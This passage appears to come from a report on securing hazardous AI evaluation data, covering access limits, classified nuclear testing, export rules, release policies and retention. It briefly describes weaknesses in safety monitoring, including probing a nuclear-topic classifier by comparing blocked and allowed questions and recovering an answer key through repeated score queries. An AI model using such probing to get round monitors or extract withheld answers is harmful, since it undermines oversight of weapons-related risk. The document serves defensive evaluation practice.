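The method's bigger drawback is the material it creates. Judging by the group sizes, participants wrote about 700 plans, since the first group produced two versions of each. Half were written with a model's help, and each plan has four to six sets of expert scores. The exercise also produced 6,829 conversations with the model. The organizers had given participants a completed sample plan to show how much detail they wanted, so hundreds of people saw at least one sensitive document before the exercise began.

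Gupta and colleagues do not describe how Amazon stored the plans, but they describe one useful precaution. Amazon told graders to lower their scores for missing or incorrect steps but not to say what the steps were or how to correct them, so the scores don't show how to improve a bad plan. However, when two graders disagree, nobody can tell from the record whether one of them missed a mistake.

### Limiting what each contributor sees

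A project can reduce the damage from a single leak by dividing the material among contributors. If the 15 BBG question writers shared the work evenly, with the minimum of three writers per task, each worked on about 23 tasks, a fifth of the total. Each of the pilot's graders saw roughly 200 to 400 of the 942 answers. The team seems to have divided the work mainly for expertise and convenience, but this also kept most contributors from seeing everything.

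The less of the material each person sees, the worse their work can get. Writers who can't see each other's questions write duplicates, and they leave gaps when each assumes that someone else has covered a topic. A checker who sees only one question can't notice that it gives away the answer to another. Amazon's experts graded each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded, so in principle a different person could have graded each stage. But Amazon also asked its experts to judge whether the parts of the plan fitted together, which required reading the whole plan.

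Some hazards also appear only when someone sees the whole collection, as the BBG team found with its task list. A workable compromise is to divide the writing among many people and give two or three closely vetted reviewers the full set of questions. The reviewers could check for gaps and for combinations of questions that reveal too much. They would not need the answers, which the organizers would keep elsewhere. If the reviewers keep finding duplicates or contradictions, the organizers have probably divided the work too finely.

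### When reviewers disagree about sensitivity

Experts often disagree about what is dangerous, and projects handle this differently. For WMDP, Li and colleagues dropped any biology or chemistry question that an expert flagged, while BioTIER included a prompt only if its reviewers reached a consensus. Amazon brought in another expert when two scores differed by at least 3 points on its 11-point scales or 30 percentage points on a likelihood estimate.

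In a hypothetical example, three reviewers work independently, and each catches 70% of the sensitive questions and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If one flag is enough to remove a question, fewer than 3% of the sensitive questions get through, but the team loses 27% of the harmless ones. If removal takes two flags, the team loses only about 3% of the harmless questions, but 22% of the sensitive ones get through. The first rule makes sense for a test that will be published, because the team can always write more questions but can't take back published ones. The second might be acceptable for a test that stays private.

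Reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things, so adding a fourth virologist may help less than adding someone who has studied how attackers work.

Averaging is riskier for judgments of danger than for judgments of accuracy. The BBG pilot used the median score and discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from it. If two experts rated an answer's danger at 3 out of 10 and a third rated it at 9, the result would be 3. The third expert might have made a mistake, or might have been the only one who recognized what the answer made possible. Discarding outliers moved the pilot's medians by less than 2%, but it could still hide individual answers that deserve a second look. A safer procedure would keep the median for the summary and have another specialist review every unusually high danger score.

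### Using AI to draft and check questions

AI could save specialists a lot of work. Two computational biologists led the design of scenarios for *DRYLAB-Bench* and used language models only as assistants. For several of Beam's tests, Reflection used a jury of three open models to judge answers or detect refusals. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI could give plans an initial score for experts to confirm, provided that evaluators first compare its scores with those of people working alone.

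An AI model's refusals can distort the test as well as slow the work. If the model drafts mild questions but refuses to draft severe ones, the test will have too many mild questions, and the team may not notice unless it counts questions by topic and severity. The model may also write questions that suit its own knowledge, or copy its own mistakes into the answer key. To check for this, the team can compare how models score on questions drafted by people and by AI. If the drafting model has an unusual advantage on its own questions, the team should rewrite them.

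Logging is harder to detect. When a writer pastes a sensitive question into a commercial chatbot, the company may keep a copy that the team can't delete. Search engines may also keep copies, so searching the web for thousands of prompts can leave much of a test in another company's records. Searching for general terms instead of the full question would reveal less, but might miss an answer that an exact search would find.

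A developer can avoid both problems by using its own models. OpenAI, for example, had a research version of GPT-4o that answered biologically risky questions without refusing. Outside evaluators usually don't have that option, but they can run an open model on a computer with no internet connection. That keeps the questions out of other companies' logs, though the model may still refuse and may be weaker than the one under test.

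The least risky jobs for AI are finding duplicates, checking arithmetic and looking for missing topics. Even these should run on the evaluator's own machines if they involve the full set of questions. Asking a model to write the hardest questions or complete an answer key is much harder to justify, because if it succeeds, it creates new hazardous material that a specialist still has to check.

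## When the facts are classified or export-controlled

The reviewers in those projects decided for themselves which questions were too sensitive to keep. For nuclear weapons, and for some chemical and biological data, reviewers have less discretion because US law restricts who may hold the material and whom they may show it to. The law can also bar an expert from confirming that an answer is right.

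### Restricted Data

Most US government secrets are secret because an official classified them under a presidential order. That order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. Biology questions that a company writes with its own money are therefore unlikely to become classified.

Nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which kept the strict controls of the wartime Manhattan Project, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* recounts. The current definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, covers "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched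 uranium) or using it to produce energy. Data stay in the category until the government declassifies them or moves them to another one.

The definition of Restricted Data applies no matter who produced the information, so a physicist who has never seen a secret document could produce some from textbooks. The regulations apply to anyone who generates information that might qualify, including companies and universities. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until an official at the Department of Energy rules on it.

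*Management of Restricted Data*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to decide that information is Restricted Data if private authors produced it without a government contract. The decision must be in writing. Even with this safeguard, a company can't safely assume that it may share its work while it waits for a decision.

In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to obtain a court order that stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a journalist without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows it to block publication of such an article.

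A test needs correct answers for marking, but if a physicist without a security clearance works out a correct answer about weapon design, that answer may be Restricted Data, and the team may have no right to keep it on its own computers. The regulations also provide for classification by compilation, which means that individually unclassified facts can become classified when they are combined. A team could therefore produce classified material by arranging unclassified facts into a well-organized set of questions.

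Much ordinary nuclear science is well outside these limits. The Atomic Energy Act (govinfo text) requires the government to continuously review what it can declassify without undue risk. A question about how a power reactor works is unlikely to cause trouble, but only people with access to classified information know exactly where the limits are.

### Why confirming an answer can disclose it

A leak doesn't automatically declassify Restricted Data, although the Department of Energy will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is credible enough. A fact can therefore be on the web and still be classified. Under the regulations, people with access to Restricted Data who come across such a fact must not confirm or add to it. They also may not comment on whether it is classified or accurate, because a comment could do more damage than the leak.

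Suppose eight websites each publish a different combination for the same safe. If a locksmith confirms that the fifth is right, a thief can open the safe on the first try, even though all eight combinations were already public. Ruling out wrong combinations also helps the thief. If the locksmith denied only the wrong ones, the thief could infer the right one from the locksmith's silence, so the only safe policy is to comment on none of them.

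Writing an answer key means confirming which answers are right. The regulations forbid a cleared expert to do this for a company's nuclear questions, even if every candidate answer came from the open web. An expert without clearance is free to do it but may not know which answers are right.

Returning only a total score doesn't fully protect the answers. If a company sent a laboratory 100 true-or-false answers, received a score of 60, changed one answer and received 61, it would know that the new answer was right. It could recover the whole answer key by repeating this for each question. A laboratory that reports scores on secret questions therefore has to limit how many times it reports them, as well as how much detail it gives.

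### Export rules and foreign colleagues

Information that isn't secret may still be subject to export controls. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) both cover information as well as goods. Under either one, showing information to a foreign colleague in the United States can count as exporting it, which lawyers call a deemed export.

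| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | State | Commerce |
| Information covered | Technical data on military items, including chemical and biological agents for use in war | Technology for goods with civilian and military uses, including listed pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment |
| Country to which the export counts as going | Every country where the colleague has held citizenship or is a permanent resident | The country of the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency |
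| Main exemptions | Information in the public domain; general principles commonly taught in schools and universities | Published information; fundamental research meant for publication |

Suppose a company in Boston employs a French virologist on a work visa, and its answer key includes controlled technology for producing a listed pathogen. Letting the virologist read the key or discussing it with them in a meeting counts as an export to France. The company may need a license first, depending on the data and the country. If the virologist became a U.S. permanent resident, neither set of rules would treat the conversation as an export.

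The exemptions for public information cover most textbook questions, though lawyers still checked WMDP before publication. The rules matter more for harder tests, which tend to rely on unpublished practical knowledge, such as a specialist's own solution to a problem that the literature doesn't cover.

Running a test can also involve an export. An evaluator who sends a controlled question to a commercial model passes it to the developer, whose staff may include foreign nationals or work abroad. How the rules apply is less clear when the model writes something controlled and a foreign grader is the first to read it. A cautious team would treat that answer as controlled and choose its graders accordingly. This shrinks an already small pool of graders, since experts in these fields come from many countries.

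### How Anthropic and the nuclear agency worked together

A private developer that wants to test for nuclear risk cannot safely write the answer key or easily get it checked. Anthropic therefore took its model to people who already had the classified information. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US nuclear weapons.

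The agency's staff spent a year red-teaming successive Claude models in a secure environment. They used the department's existing version of Amazon's cloud, which can hold Top Secret data, according to Briefly's summary of Gault (2025), *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. This let the staff ask sensitive questions and judge the answers without showing either to the company.

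The agency then used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators, meaning signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

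Anthropic and the agency still had to check that the classifier worked. The agency couldn't share classified examples, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. Instead, Anthropic took some example prompts from the agency and generated synthetic ones, some concerning and others harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the scores against the intended labels. Anthropic then made changes based on the agency's comments, and they repeated the process.

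By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

The method kept most of the secrets inside the agency. But because the indicators had to be fit to share, they may leave out some of the most sensitive signs, and Anthropic has no way to tell. The agency could check by running classified prompts through a copy of the classifier inside the secure environment. It wouldn't have to show Anthropic the prompts, although a detailed account of the failures might reveal some of them.

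A filter can also accidentally reveal which details the government cares about, because a patient user could compare the nuclear questions it visibly blocks with very similar ones it lets through. Monitoring conversations without alerting the user, as Anthropic describes, reveals less.

### What the 96% figure measures

Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, mislabeled the other 5.2% as harmless, and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported the 5.2% as the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged, and was later corrected.

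These percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, since the classifier's only mistakes were concerning prompts it missed. For example, the percentages would fit a set of 316 prompts in which 85 were harmless and 231 were concerning, with the classifier missing 12 of the concerning ones.

Zero false alarms on so few harmless prompts is only weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 3.5%, a test with 85 harmless prompts would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. Real traffic also contains a far higher share of harmless conversations than the test did. Suppose there are 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics and 100 concerning ones, and the false-alarm rate is 1%. The classifier would flag 1,000 harmless conversations and about 95 of the concerning ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

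The classifier did raise false alarms once it was in use. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled those conversations harmless. Anthropic took this as evidence for combining tools, which seems right. The classifier's test results alone are also a poor guide to how the whole system performs.

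The classifier did catch prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. But they were writing deliberately concerning prompts, and someone trying to avoid notice would probably be harder to catch. The synthetic prompts may have been similarly easy to classify. Anthropic improved the classifier over several rounds of testing, and it doesn't establish that the final figures came from prompts it hadn't used to make those improvements.

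These figures measure how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much Claude could help someone design a weapon. A classifier could sort conversations well or badly regardless of the ability of the model behind it, so the 96% isn't evidence that Claude can't help design a nuclear weapon. The year of red-teaming did test Claude's ability, but Anthropic's account gives no findings from it.

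### Whether a model can know secrets that nobody taught it

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, dismisses Anthropic's promise as "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if nobody trained Claude on nuclear secrets, it can't reveal any and the classifier is unnecessary. By the same reasoning, a nuclear test of such a model would mostly show what its developer had left out of the training data.

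In Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, Siva Rajamanickam similarly said that commercial models often fall short on questions relevant to the agency's mission because they lack access to the specialized data. Rajamanickam leads a project in which three weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, trained a shared model on data that each kept to itself. They exchanged only the model's weights.

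That partly supports Khlaaf. The laboratories want help with advanced work, and a model that isn't good enough for them could still be useful to someone starting from much less. Gault's article points out that the original science is 80 years old and that North Korea got the bomb without a chatbot. This is a good reason to doubt that a determined state needs Claude. It also suggests that modern secrets aren't the only thing worth testing for, since a country can evidently build a bomb without America's most closely held ones.

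The case for testing is that a model that reasons well about physics might work out sensitive facts from public science. People can sometimes do this, which is why Restricted Data law exists in its present form. In a partial precedent from chemistry, software that Urbina and colleagues tested produced known chemical warfare agents from public data. Nuclear weapons may be less open to this approach, because some of the knowledge comes from experiments that nobody can repeat on paper, and reasoning can't supply the nuclear material.

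Scientists with security clearances could settle much of the disagreement by testing models on two sets of questions. One set would cover facts known only from secret experiments, and the other would cover conclusions that a very good physicist could reach from open literature. If a model failed both sets, Khlaaf would be right about that model. If it failed the first but did well on the second, the argument from training data would no longer hold. The scientists would have to repeat the test as models improved, and the public would probably learn only the overall result.

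Running such a test inside a government facility also keeps possible Restricted Data off a company's ordinary servers. If a model worked out something secret on those servers, the company would be storing a record of it, and nobody on its staff could tell whether that record was Restricted Data.

Khlaaf's argument is also stronger against the test than against the classifier. Even if Claude has nothing secret to reveal, the company may want to know when someone is trying to use Claude to develop a nuclear weapon, and the classifier would help spot that person.

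### Classified testing by the government in 2026

Nuclear red-teaming began as an arrangement between one company and one agency. In May 2026, the government expanded opportunities for classified tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body since renamed CAISSI that later worked with Scale AI on DualChem. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. Experts from across the government may take part, and developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

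By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but that total doesn't show how many concerned weapons or used classified material. OpenAI and Anthropic had also renegotiated their existing agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons as the center's main concerns. The center had no permanent basis in law, so a later administration could easily end the arrangement.

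In June the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to require a license for new models. It doesn't mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so the fact that a model went through the process is no evidence that anyone tested whether it can help design them.

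The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but kept it secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, confirmed that the framework was about hacking. It was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model.

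The secrecy has continued even after a lawsuit. In November the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Information about the center's own tests has become scarcer too. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November the center had a new name, no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cites two former officials who said the government had recently asked the center's staff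 to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Some results have still come out, such as those from DualChem, which Scale published in October.

Secrecy is easy to justify for a nuclear answer key but harder to justify for the rest of a testing program, such as which dangers it covers and who checks the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the secret standard for cyber capabilities and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers as independent assessors, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

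The proposal is about hacking, but it would suit weapons tests at least as well. A second cleared team could mark a sample of the same answers, and the government could keep the questions secret but publish how often the two teams agreed. The second review would take more time and expose the material to more people.

In the latest commitments, made in early December, companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety, as Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The reported milestones cover company oversight and controls on what models can access, not tests of whether models can help design weapons. An auditor could examine most of those controls without a security clearance, but would need one to check the answers in a classified test of a model's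 nuclear weapons knowledge.

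## Deciding who may hold the data

Where no secrecy law applies, the people who hold a test must set their own rules about who may see it. They usually sort the material by hazard and set stricter conditions for the more dangerous parts. They must also decide who enforces those conditions and how long anyone should keep the files.

### BioTIER's three tiers

SecureBio sorted the 542 prompts in *BioTIER*, its refusal test, by who should be able to get an answer from a model:

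- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a narrow set of topics with the highest risk. SecureBio wants developers to remove this material from training data and models to refuse it.
- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern (149 prompts) covers work that someone could misuse but that scientists need. Verified researchers with institutional oversight should get answers.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary. Everyone should get answers.

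SecureBio's one exception for the top tier is for biosecurity researchers, who may need access to check whether a developer has removed the dangerous knowledge. They would first have to pass additional, in-depth vetting. A separate label marks prompts about pathogens on government control lists, so a developer could keep those closed even to verified scientists.

The tiers govern a model's answers. SecureBio has a simpler rule for sharing the prompts themselves. It takes requests from people who want them for legitimate model evaluation, such as AI developers and biosecurity researchers. It could also use the tiers to decide which prompts to share. A team that studies only whether models refuse too much needs just the 144 prompts in the lowest tier, so SecureBio could withhold the other 398.

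Vetting has weaknesses at any tier. SecureBio points out that people share credentials, institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff, and confirming someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions. Access conditions can also shut out capable newcomers. For example, SecureBio offers the data behind its paper to organizations with a track record in AI safety research.

### Levels designed for training data

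Bloomfield and colleagues designed their five biosecurity data levels for new pathogen data that people might use to train AI models, not for test questions. Each level depends on what a model could learn from the data, and the evidence about this is still early. The levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite their similar names.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
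|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern; most biological data belong here | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users, with hardware keys |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, inside a secure environment |
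| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance, inside a secure environment |

These levels would be a poor guide for most tests, because they fit only tests that come with biological data files. The listed data types are mainly genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements. An answer key that explains in words how to rescue a failed experiment is none of these, so it would probably fall into level 0 and have no protection.

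The controls carry over better. One is minimization, or giving each user only the data their task requires. Another is a tamper-proof log of who opened which file and when. Software can also flag unusual behavior, such as a large download a week before someone leaves their job, without reading the content.

For the highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments, where researchers run their code on the data without taking a copy away, and a person checks whatever leaves. OpenSAFELY, a platform for health records in England, already works this way. An outside researcher could test a new marking program on a sensitive answer key and leave with only the total scores. The checker would have to limit repeated runs, because small changes in a total can reveal individual answers.

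Bloomfield and colleagues also want clear rules, a neutral arbiter, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They cite the US National Institutes of Health committees that control access to human genetic data. These committees can take months to decide, and their refusals are hard to challenge. Similarly, an evaluator with sole control over who sees its test questions could turn away the researchers most likely to find mistakes in them, and a neutral arbiter would make that harder.

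### Three release policies

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) publicly released the code and all 3,000 questions from *SciHazard* so that others could reproduce the evaluation. The questions, 2,400 hazardous and 600 harmless, cover 12 subjects, including law and economics as well as biology and chemistry.

Releasing the questions lets others check the work. For example, three language models voted on the severity of each question, and human experts handled only ties and refusals. Anyone who distrusts the votes can rate the questions again. But nobody can withdraw the questions now, and a developer could train a model to refuse these particular ones without making it safer in general. Li, Xiong and colleagues had already rated every question from 1 to 5 for severity, so they could have published the lower levels and restricted the rest.

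*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) uses 480 prompts to test how much risky biomedical detail models disclose, and makes only some of its material public. The public release includes the risk categories, marking rubric, analysis code, overall results and versions of the scenarios with sensitive details removed. The original high-risk prompts and the most dangerous responses are available only on request. Applicants must state their purpose, intended use, institutional affiliation and plan for handling the data, and agree not to redistribute it. They may receive only the part they need.

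Zhu and colleagues sort responses by how much each one discloses. They can generally share refusals and general explanations after routine screening. They may remove details from more technical responses, and they withhold complete procedures from the public. They can publish the marks separately from the responses, so outsiders can repeat the statistical analysis without reading anything hazardous.

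Outsiders need the text of the responses to check whether the marks are right. When Zhu and colleagues compared their marking software with human judgments on 250 responses, about 15% of the responses it had flagged as detailed were false alarms. The policy also doesn't specify who decides on requests or when approved users must delete their copies.

A wholly private set, such as Meta's tests or DualChem, gives outsiders even less information, though how much less depends on what the holder publishes. In the pilot of the bacterial benchmark B3, readers could tell that some percentages were impossible because the results were broken down rather than published as a single overall score.

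| Policy | What outsiders can repeat | What they can check | Security | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full public release | The whole test | Every question | None after release | Short, because developers can train on it |
| Public methods, restricted prompts and answers | The statistics, or the whole test with approval | The method, and the marking with approval | Depends on the weakest approved holder | Longer, but each copy adds risk |
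| Wholly private | Nothing | Only what the holder publishes | Depends on one holder | Longest |

The risk of a leak grows with the number of organizations that hold the data and the length of time they keep it. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in any year, independently of the others. With five holders, the chance of at least one leak within three years is 14%. With 50 holders it is 78%, but it falls to about 40% if they all delete their copies after one year. The 1% is invented, but setting a deletion date is an easy way to reduce the risk whatever the true rate is.

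Full release makes sense for harmless substitutes, where replication matters more than secrecy. For a test with hazardous answers, the middle policy seems better than complete privacy, as long as at least one outside team can inspect everything. Otherwise, the public has to trust the holder's account of the questions and the marking.

### Choosing a custodian

A developer has advantages as custodian. It knows its own models, can test them before release with safeguards off, and already needs strong security to protect their weights. It can also hire biologists and chemists. But a bad result could delay a product it wants to sell, and it can't test a rival's unreleased model. If every developer keeps its own test, there are more places to steal hazardous data from, and the developers' scores aren't comparable.

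An independent evaluator can test models from many companies. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports repeated tests of models from ten developers in October and early November. The share of hazardous prompts that Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. The share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% in a week, while it still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. SecureBio traced both changes to filters around the models. A developer might not volunteer that its model had begun refusing fewer hazardous prompts, and it couldn't have compared its own results with those of the other developers.

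SecureBio has the biological expertise, but a small nonprofit probably can't match a large company's spending on security. It also has financial ties to the industry, since several AI firms helped pay to develop BioTIER, alongside philanthropic funders. According to the paper, funders had no role in the risk categories, the prompts or the analysis, and didn't review the manuscript. That protects one study from their influence, but an evaluator may still hesitate to offend companies whose money or early access it will want in the future.

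A government body can offer secure buildings, staff with clearances and, if the law allows, the power to demand access. It is the only realistic choice for classified nuclear questions. Britain's AI Security Institute also has technical expertise because it employs people who used to work at OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Their experience helps the institute understand the models, but it also creates personal ties to the companies whose models the institute tests.

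The institute also has organizational ties to AI companies. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the partners in the institute's Alignment Project, which OpenAI also supports. The project funds research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. It is separate from weapons testing, so any conflict of interest is indirect. Political control may be a bigger concern for a government custodian, given the reported halt to the US testing center's public reports.

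None of the three is a good choice for every task. For sensitive biology tests, an independent evaluator could reasonably write the questions and mark the answers, while a government body hosts the test in a secure environment and developers supply the models. A panel with no stake in the results could rule on requests for access. Sharing one test would avoid having a separate hazardous test at each company, but a single breach could expose it, and any gaps in it would affect every developer's results. A second team should therefore keep some questions of its own.

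### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which relies heavily on industry support, in October 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reprint the UK government's statement, describes the lab as an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The public money is part of a £165 million biosecurity program, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The other £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

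The companies' share is mostly credits for using their models. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes that program as sponsored access to its biology model for trusted developers of defensive tools. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, are also partners.

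The lab will start with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The announcement gives it no role in testing models or holding test data. The AI Security Institute already evaluates models, and it is to receive another £120 million, according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. (The article prints the amounts in euros, but they match the government's figures in pounds.)

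The companies' support is not a major problem for the work the lab has announced, because they gain little from a bad vaccine or a missed outbreak. It would matter much more if the government later asked the lab to judge OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, since up to two-thirds of the lab's announced resources would then come from the companies under test. The lab can spend the credits only on those companies' models, so it would also struggle to replace the credits after a dispute.

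Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a neutral arbiter shouldn't be made up of patrons of the people it oversees. A lab that depended on the companies it judged would have a similar problem. The government could avoid this by leaving test data with the AI Security Institute, or by paying for any testing work entirely from public funds. The lab is due to have a scientific advisory committee, but the government hasn't yet published the details. If that committee oversaw test data, its members' ties to the companies would matter too.

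### Access and deletion for an invented test

Suppose an independent evaluator writes 200 open-ended questions about virology experiments that went wrong. Reviewers decide that 140 are safe to share with approved organizations and 60 are not. The evaluator asks each of four models every question ten times, which produces 8,000 transcripts. Graders find that 600 of these contain accurate, detailed answers to the sensitive questions.

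| Material | Who may see it | When to review access | When to destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method and overall scores | Anyone | Before publication | Never |
| 140 less sensitive questions | Approved organizations, under a written agreement | Every year | When the test retires; outside copies at the end of each project |
| 60 sensitive questions | Named staff and auditors, in a secure environment | Every six months | When the test retires, unless another custodian needs them |
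| Answer key | Graders, only for the questions they mark, in a secure environment | Every six months | With the questions |
| 600 accurate, detailed transcripts | Assigned graders and an auditor, in a secure environment | Within a week of each run | 90 days after the result is final, except a sample of 100 |
| Other 7,400 transcripts | Named staff at first; approved organizations after screening | After grading | One year after the result is final |
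| Scores for each question | Named staff and auditors | At each new model | When the test retires |

The detailed transcripts need the earliest review because nobody could assess them before the models wrote them. They are also kept for the shortest time, but 90 days gives a developer time to dispute the grading, and keeping a sample after that lets an auditor check it. If graders had made mistakes on 10% of the 600 transcripts, the error rate in a random sample of 100 would usually be within about 5 or 6 percentage points of that figure. Deleting everything would reduce the risk slightly more but leave no way to investigate a suspicious result.

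The evaluator should store the score for each question under a code number, away from the questions and transcripts. A thief would then need both the scores and the transcripts to learn which answers the graders had judged correct. The evaluator can publish the overall scores, although it may need to withhold findings about particular topics.

Some events should trigger a review before the scheduled date. If a journal publishes the answer to one of the sensitive questions, the reviewers might move that question to the less restricted group, unless including it would draw attention to the answer. If they discover a new danger in a question they have already shared, they can stop issuing copies but can't be sure of recovering the old ones. Starting with strict access and relaxing it later is therefore safer.

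The evaluator should retire the test once its results no longer affect any decision, for instance because every new model scores near the top. The 60 sensitive questions might still help check harmless substitutes, as WMDP's 122 withheld questions did, but 60 are too few to do this well alone. They are worth keeping only if a trusted custodian can pool them with questions from other retired tests. Otherwise, the evaluator should destroy them.

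When the evaluator destroys the dataset, it has to destroy backups and graders' notes as well as the main files. If it encrypted every copy from the start, it can make them all unreadable by destroying the keys. It can require approved organizations to confirm in writing that they have deleted their copies, though it can't fully verify this. The companies whose models it tested may also have logs of the questions, so before sending the first question, the evaluator needs to agree with them on how long they may keep those logs.

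## Running the test without leaking it

An evaluator can keep its questions secret until it runs the test, when it has to give them to the model. If only the developer can run that model, the questions have to go onto the developer's computers.

### The path of a question

Most outside tests of a proprietary model go through an API, a connection that lets the evaluator's software send prompts to a model on the developer's servers. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version. SecureBio, which also tested the model, explains that a railfree version has no filters around it and no trained tendency to refuse.

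Running a test once can send each question to the developer's servers many times. SecureBio had a week in April 2026 to test two early versions of GPT-5.5. It asked each of the 322 questions in its Virology Capabilities Test at least ten times, sending OpenAI's servers more than 3,000 prompts for this test alone. A developer that writes its own questions can keep them in-house. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI labels only two of nine biological and chemical tests as external, one by SecureBio and one by the US government's testing center.

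A model's host can record each prompt, the account that sent it and the model's answer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer could in principle watch everything an evaluator does through its API. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store what those customers send. Bucknall and colleagues thought it unclear whether outside evaluators get this promise or could verify that it was kept. An engineer could accidentally leak a test by building a training set from old logs without knowing that the test was in them.

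Grading can expose more than running the test does. An evaluator can mark multiple-choice answers on its own machine, but open-ended answers need a person or another model to compare them with a rubric. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, for example, has 96 questions, each with a list of things an answer must and must not include. If an evaluator used a commercial model to mark such a test, it would send the question, the answer and the rubric to another AI company, even after withholding the rubric from the company being tested. Using human graders or a model on the evaluator's own computers avoids this.

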